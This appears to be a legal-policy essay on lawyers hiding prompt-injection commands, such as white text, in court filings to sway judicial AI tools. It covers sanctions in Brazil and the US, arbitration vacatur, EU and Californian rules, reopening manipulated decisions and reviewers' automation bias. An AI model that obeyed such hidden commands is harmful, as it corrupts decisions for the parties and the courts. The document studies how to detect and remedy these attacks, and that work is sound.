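Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports the regional labour court's account that the judge in the Parauapebas case decided only after a person had checked Galileu's alert. That division of work is sensible even if the account is not exact. The Minas Gerais defensive prompt instead instructs the model exposed to the suspected manipulation to draft the condemnation. Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) adopted the note containing that prompt in July, together with a federal court's security protocol.

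### Hearing the accused before punishing them

Judge Spader heard Elliott before imposing a sanction. A Tarde reports that Luanna de Sousa Alves, one of the two lawyers in the Parauapebas case, says she was a former partner of the other lawyer, worked in different areas of law and had no access to the file before the ruling. If her account is true, the court fined someone who might have had a complete defence.

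Her account is hard to reconcile with a joint statement in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. In it, both lawyers said they had wanted to protect their client from AI, and that the command was aimed at the defence pleading, which lawyers write, not at the judge. A hearing would have let the judge test both explanations.

Professional bodies have acted even faster. Two days after the ruling, the Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that another state's bar suspended a lawyer before the court's formal notice arrived, citing the public ruling and the attention it had drawn. That suspension still needed the bar council's approval. A lawyer can lose clients during a suspension even if the inquiry later clears them, so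 before suspending anyone, a bar should at least check who created and uploaded the file.

### What each legal basis requires

Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure gives judges two main grounds for a fine. Article 77 sets out duties such as telling the truth and not obstructing decisions, and allows fines of up to 20% of the value of the claim for offending the dignity of justice. Article 80 defines bad-faith litigation, which includes altering the truth, using a case to pursue an illegal aim and acting recklessly. Under Article 81, the offender may have to pay a fine of up to 10% and cover the opponent's losses and legal fees.

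CIJMG classes invented citations as negligence and hidden instructions as inherently deliberate. The rule on hidden instructions is too strong, since a lawyer who unknowingly copies a template that contains them has been careless at most. The warning that CIJMG requires before an Article 77 fine gives an honest party a chance to investigate, although a dishonest one can deny hiding anything.

By October 2026, Brazilian courts had punished several more attempts. Estado de Minas reports that Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 over a command in a petition's header, which the court's security module had detected. He rejected the lawyer's claim not to have known about it. A panel of the Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality, rather than the lawyer who signed its appeal, 10% of the value of its claim because the appeal contained white text. The municipality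 may have known nothing about the text.

Article 347 of Brazil's Penal Code punishes procedural fraud with three months to two years of detention plus a fine. The offence covers artificially altering the state of a place, thing or person during a case in order to mislead a judge or court expert. CIJMG thinks hiding a command in a document could qualify, but Sagin calls this disputed. A command aimed only at the opponent's software would be particularly hard to prosecute under this article, because the offence requires intent to mislead the judge or expert.

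US courts rely mainly on their inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided against a special rule on generative AI because it considered its existing powers sufficient. Its procedural rules allow it to discipline lawyers after giving them notice and a chance to respond. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Spader also relied on the good-faith certification that Connecticut requires of filers. Spader treated the concealment itself as evidence of a malicious purpose, Berman reports.

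Federal courts usually require a finding of bad faith before imposing sanctions under their inherent power, and many require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not". In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a former government lawyer had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations from an AI tool. It limited the sanction to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes a New York judge who imposed case-ending sanctions after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations.

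A fine leaves an arbitral award in place, but Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award that a party procured by "corruption, fraud, or undue means". Appeals courts generally require clear and convincing evidence of the fraud, a material connection to an issue in the arbitration, and proof that reasonable diligence would not have exposed the fraud in time. In *Bonar v. Dean Witter Reynolds* (1988), an appeals court set aside part of an award because an expert witness had lied about his credentials. The losing side did not have to prove that the arbitrators would otherwise have decided differently.

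| Legal basis | Intent | Must the attempt succeed? | Proof and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Article 77 | The Parauapebas court treated the hidden text as deliberate sabotage | No, according to that court | CIJMG calls for a prior warning |
| Brazil, Articles 80 and 81 | Bad faith, which can include recklessness | Not for the fine, though compensation requires a loss | The judge decides within the case |
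| Brazil, Penal Code Article 347 | An aim to mislead a judge or expert | No | Criminal prosecution |
| US inherent power | Usually bad faith | No | Notice and a chance to respond, often with clear and convincing evidence |
| Federal Arbitration Act, section 10 | Fraud or similarly improper conduct | It must relate to an issue in the award | Clear and convincing evidence that diligence would not have found earlier |

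In a case about hidden text, the main obstacle could be showing diligence. The owner could have found a sentence in white text by pasting the exhibit into a plain text editor, and courts may come to expect parties to do so. Missing a good forgery is easier to excuse. Persuasive framing of true facts is not fraud, so none of these provisions helps a party who lost because the opponent's wording influenced the model's decision.

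### How little the court reviewed in *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia, a buyer of computer games, brought antitrust claims against Valve, which owns the Steam store, and estimated his damages at $3,266.72. An arbitrator ruled for Valve in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the ruling aside, partly because he believed the arbitrator had handed his role to AI.

Reason's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* sets out LaPaglia's evidence. He said that the award contained uncited facts that were not in the record, including a remark about horror elements on the Roblox game platform. His lawyer's clerk also asked ChatGPT about the paragraph containing that remark, and it answered that AI had probably written it. Any arbitrator should explain the missing sources, but ChatGPT's answer is almost worthless as evidence. Valve replied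 that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citations that AI had fabricated.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California never considered whether the arbitrator had used AI. The judge dismissed the petition on 9 December because it raised no question of federal law and did not involve more than $75,000. The award gave LaPaglia nothing, and the judge refused to count the legal fees he hoped to win in a new arbitration toward that amount. In *Tesla Motors, Inc. v. Balan* (2025), Judge VanDyke had already held that the facts supporting jurisdiction must appear in the petition itself. According to Valve, a Washington state court had confirmed the award in June.

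Most consumers with small claims would face the same limit and have to use a state court. NCLC's *Implications latest Supreme Court arbitration case* explains that federal jurisdiction over an award can also depend on how the arbitration began, so the limit may not apply to someone who first sued in federal court.

Even a court with jurisdiction cannot correct most of an arbitrator's mistakes. National Law Review's *Arbitrator's Error in Awarding Attorney's Fees Did Not Warrant Vacatur* (2026) describes an arbitrator who awarded legal fees after apparently forgetting that the parties had agreed to bear their own on some claims. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* reports that the appeals court accepted that this factual error had decided the issue but upheld the award anyway. The same court upheld another award in April 2026 although the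 arbitrators had not ensured that the hearing was recorded, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn't Invalidate Arbitrators' Award* (2026).

In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough either. A party who shows that a bad summary misled the arbitrator will therefore probably lose unless they can also prove that the opponent's fraud caused it.

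### The operator's legal duties

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It does the same for similar systems in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and to resist attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The Act also requires human oversight and requires the people using such a system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

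These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare material for a person's assessment. A developer might claim this exemption for a summariser, even though a hidden instruction usually affects the summary first.

Brazil's Resolution 615/2025, in force since July 2025, allows courts to use AI only as an aid and leaves the judge fully responsible for reviewing its output, according to Sagin. According to CIJMG, it also requires security and audit trails. The conference paper *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* goes further and treats a failure to detect hidden prompts as a possible breach. A duty to detect every attack would be impossible to meet, so a fairer test would be whether the court used reasonable checks and fixed known weaknesses.

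California's SB 574, which bans delegating arbitral decisions to generative AI, became law on 30 September 2026. Under the final text (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026), arbitrators may rely on AI-generated information from outside the record only if they tell the parties first and, where practical, let them comment. The new section sets no penalty, so a losing party would probably have to argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers.

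An earlier, stricter version of California's SB 574 would have barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision and made them expressly responsible for the whole award (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574*, 2026). The AAA opposed the bill. The final text doesn't settle whether an arbitrator who approves an AI-drafted award has delegated part of the decision. Before the bill passed, Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban could conflict with federal arbitration law.

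### Reopening a closed decision

People need decisions to become final. A contractor who wins $60,000 may spend it on wages and materials, and a losing owner will always have a reason to look for something suspicious in the case file. But a party who forged evidence has a much weaker claim to keep the result than one who benefited from a software error. An institution can therefore allow more time to reopen a case against a proven manipulator than against an honest winner.

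Time limits in arbitration are short. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a party must give notice of a request to set aside an award within three months of its delivery. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed a challenge years later, after it emerged that the head of the panel had falsely claimed to be a lawyer, but other parties can't count on such an exception. A provider that wants to reopen manipulated cases itself needs the parties' agreement in advance, because rules like the AAA's limit corrections after an award is signed.

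A marketplace can set its own reopening period in its terms. It might accept requests for a year after the decision if the party offers specific evidence of manipulation that could have affected the result. A proven manipulator should pay for the new decision. If nobody can identify the manipulator, the institution should pay, because it chose the system and can spread the cost across all its cases. Having to pay gives the institution a reason not to look for old errors, so an outside auditor should check some closed files.

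One manipulation may affect many decisions. Suppose 1,200 closed cases contain the same hidden sentence, and the operator reruns each case twice, once with the original file and once with a clean copy that omits the sentence. The outcome differs from the recorded one in 60 cases (5%) with the original and in 96 (8%) with the clean copy. Because 60 outcomes changed even with the sentence in place, the sentence may account for only about 36 of the 96 changes. Nobody can tell which 36, so a person should read all 96 files.

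The other 1,104 decisions may also contain errors, because a rerun can repeat a flawed result by chance. If a reviewer reads 100 of them at random and finds none wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3%, so as many as about 33 of the 1,104 could still be wrong. The comparison also requires the model that originally decided the cases. If its developer has withdrawn it, the operator can't separate the effect of the hidden sentence from the effect of changing models.

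For very small claims, compensation may be cheaper than a new decision. Paying $30 to each of 1,200 people who lost to the manipulator would cost $36,000, whereas reviewing each case for an hour at $50 an hour would cost $60,000. Either way, the institution should correct the record, or the old decisions could influence new ones. It should also rerun any later case in which the system retrieved one of the old decisions, with that decision removed.

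### Whether reviewers will overrule a machine's draft

A human reviewer can stop a manipulated decision only by disagreeing with the AI's draft when it is wrong. There appear to be no public figures on how often arbitrators change AI-drafted awards, and the best recent numbers come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six patient cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically.

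Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A judge has more time than a radiologist and two parties pointing out errors, so these rates may not carry over to legal work. However, a fluent draft gives reasons for its conclusion, which may make it more persuasive than a bare rating.

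A reviewer handling a flagged case should read the filings and write down a provisional answer before opening the AI system's draft. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced participants' accuracy more when they received it before making their own judgment than when they received it afterwards.

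An operator can measure how much its reviewers defer to the AI's drafts by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers correct, as long as someone removes the ones they miss before any award goes out. If reviewers catch 36 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 48% and 72%. At a catch rate of 60%, a manipulation that altered 20 drafts a year would still produce about eight wrong decisions. Counting how often reviewers change drafts is less useful, because a low number could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them carefully.

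### Errors that stay uncorrected

Some parties give up before there is a decision that could be reopened. An owner who sees a provisional ruling based on a forged invoice may settle for $40,000, and he would then have to challenge the settlement. A small business may close while it waits for money it was owed. If the institution kept only the extracted text, nobody may be able to prove that a sentence was hidden or a photograph was altered.

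An honest party can remain under suspicion even after a reviewer clears them, because the other side has seen the notice of suspected manipulation and may repeat the accusation elsewhere. If the manipulation is discovered only after the deadline for challenging an award, a court may leave the award in force even if the fraud is no longer in doubt.
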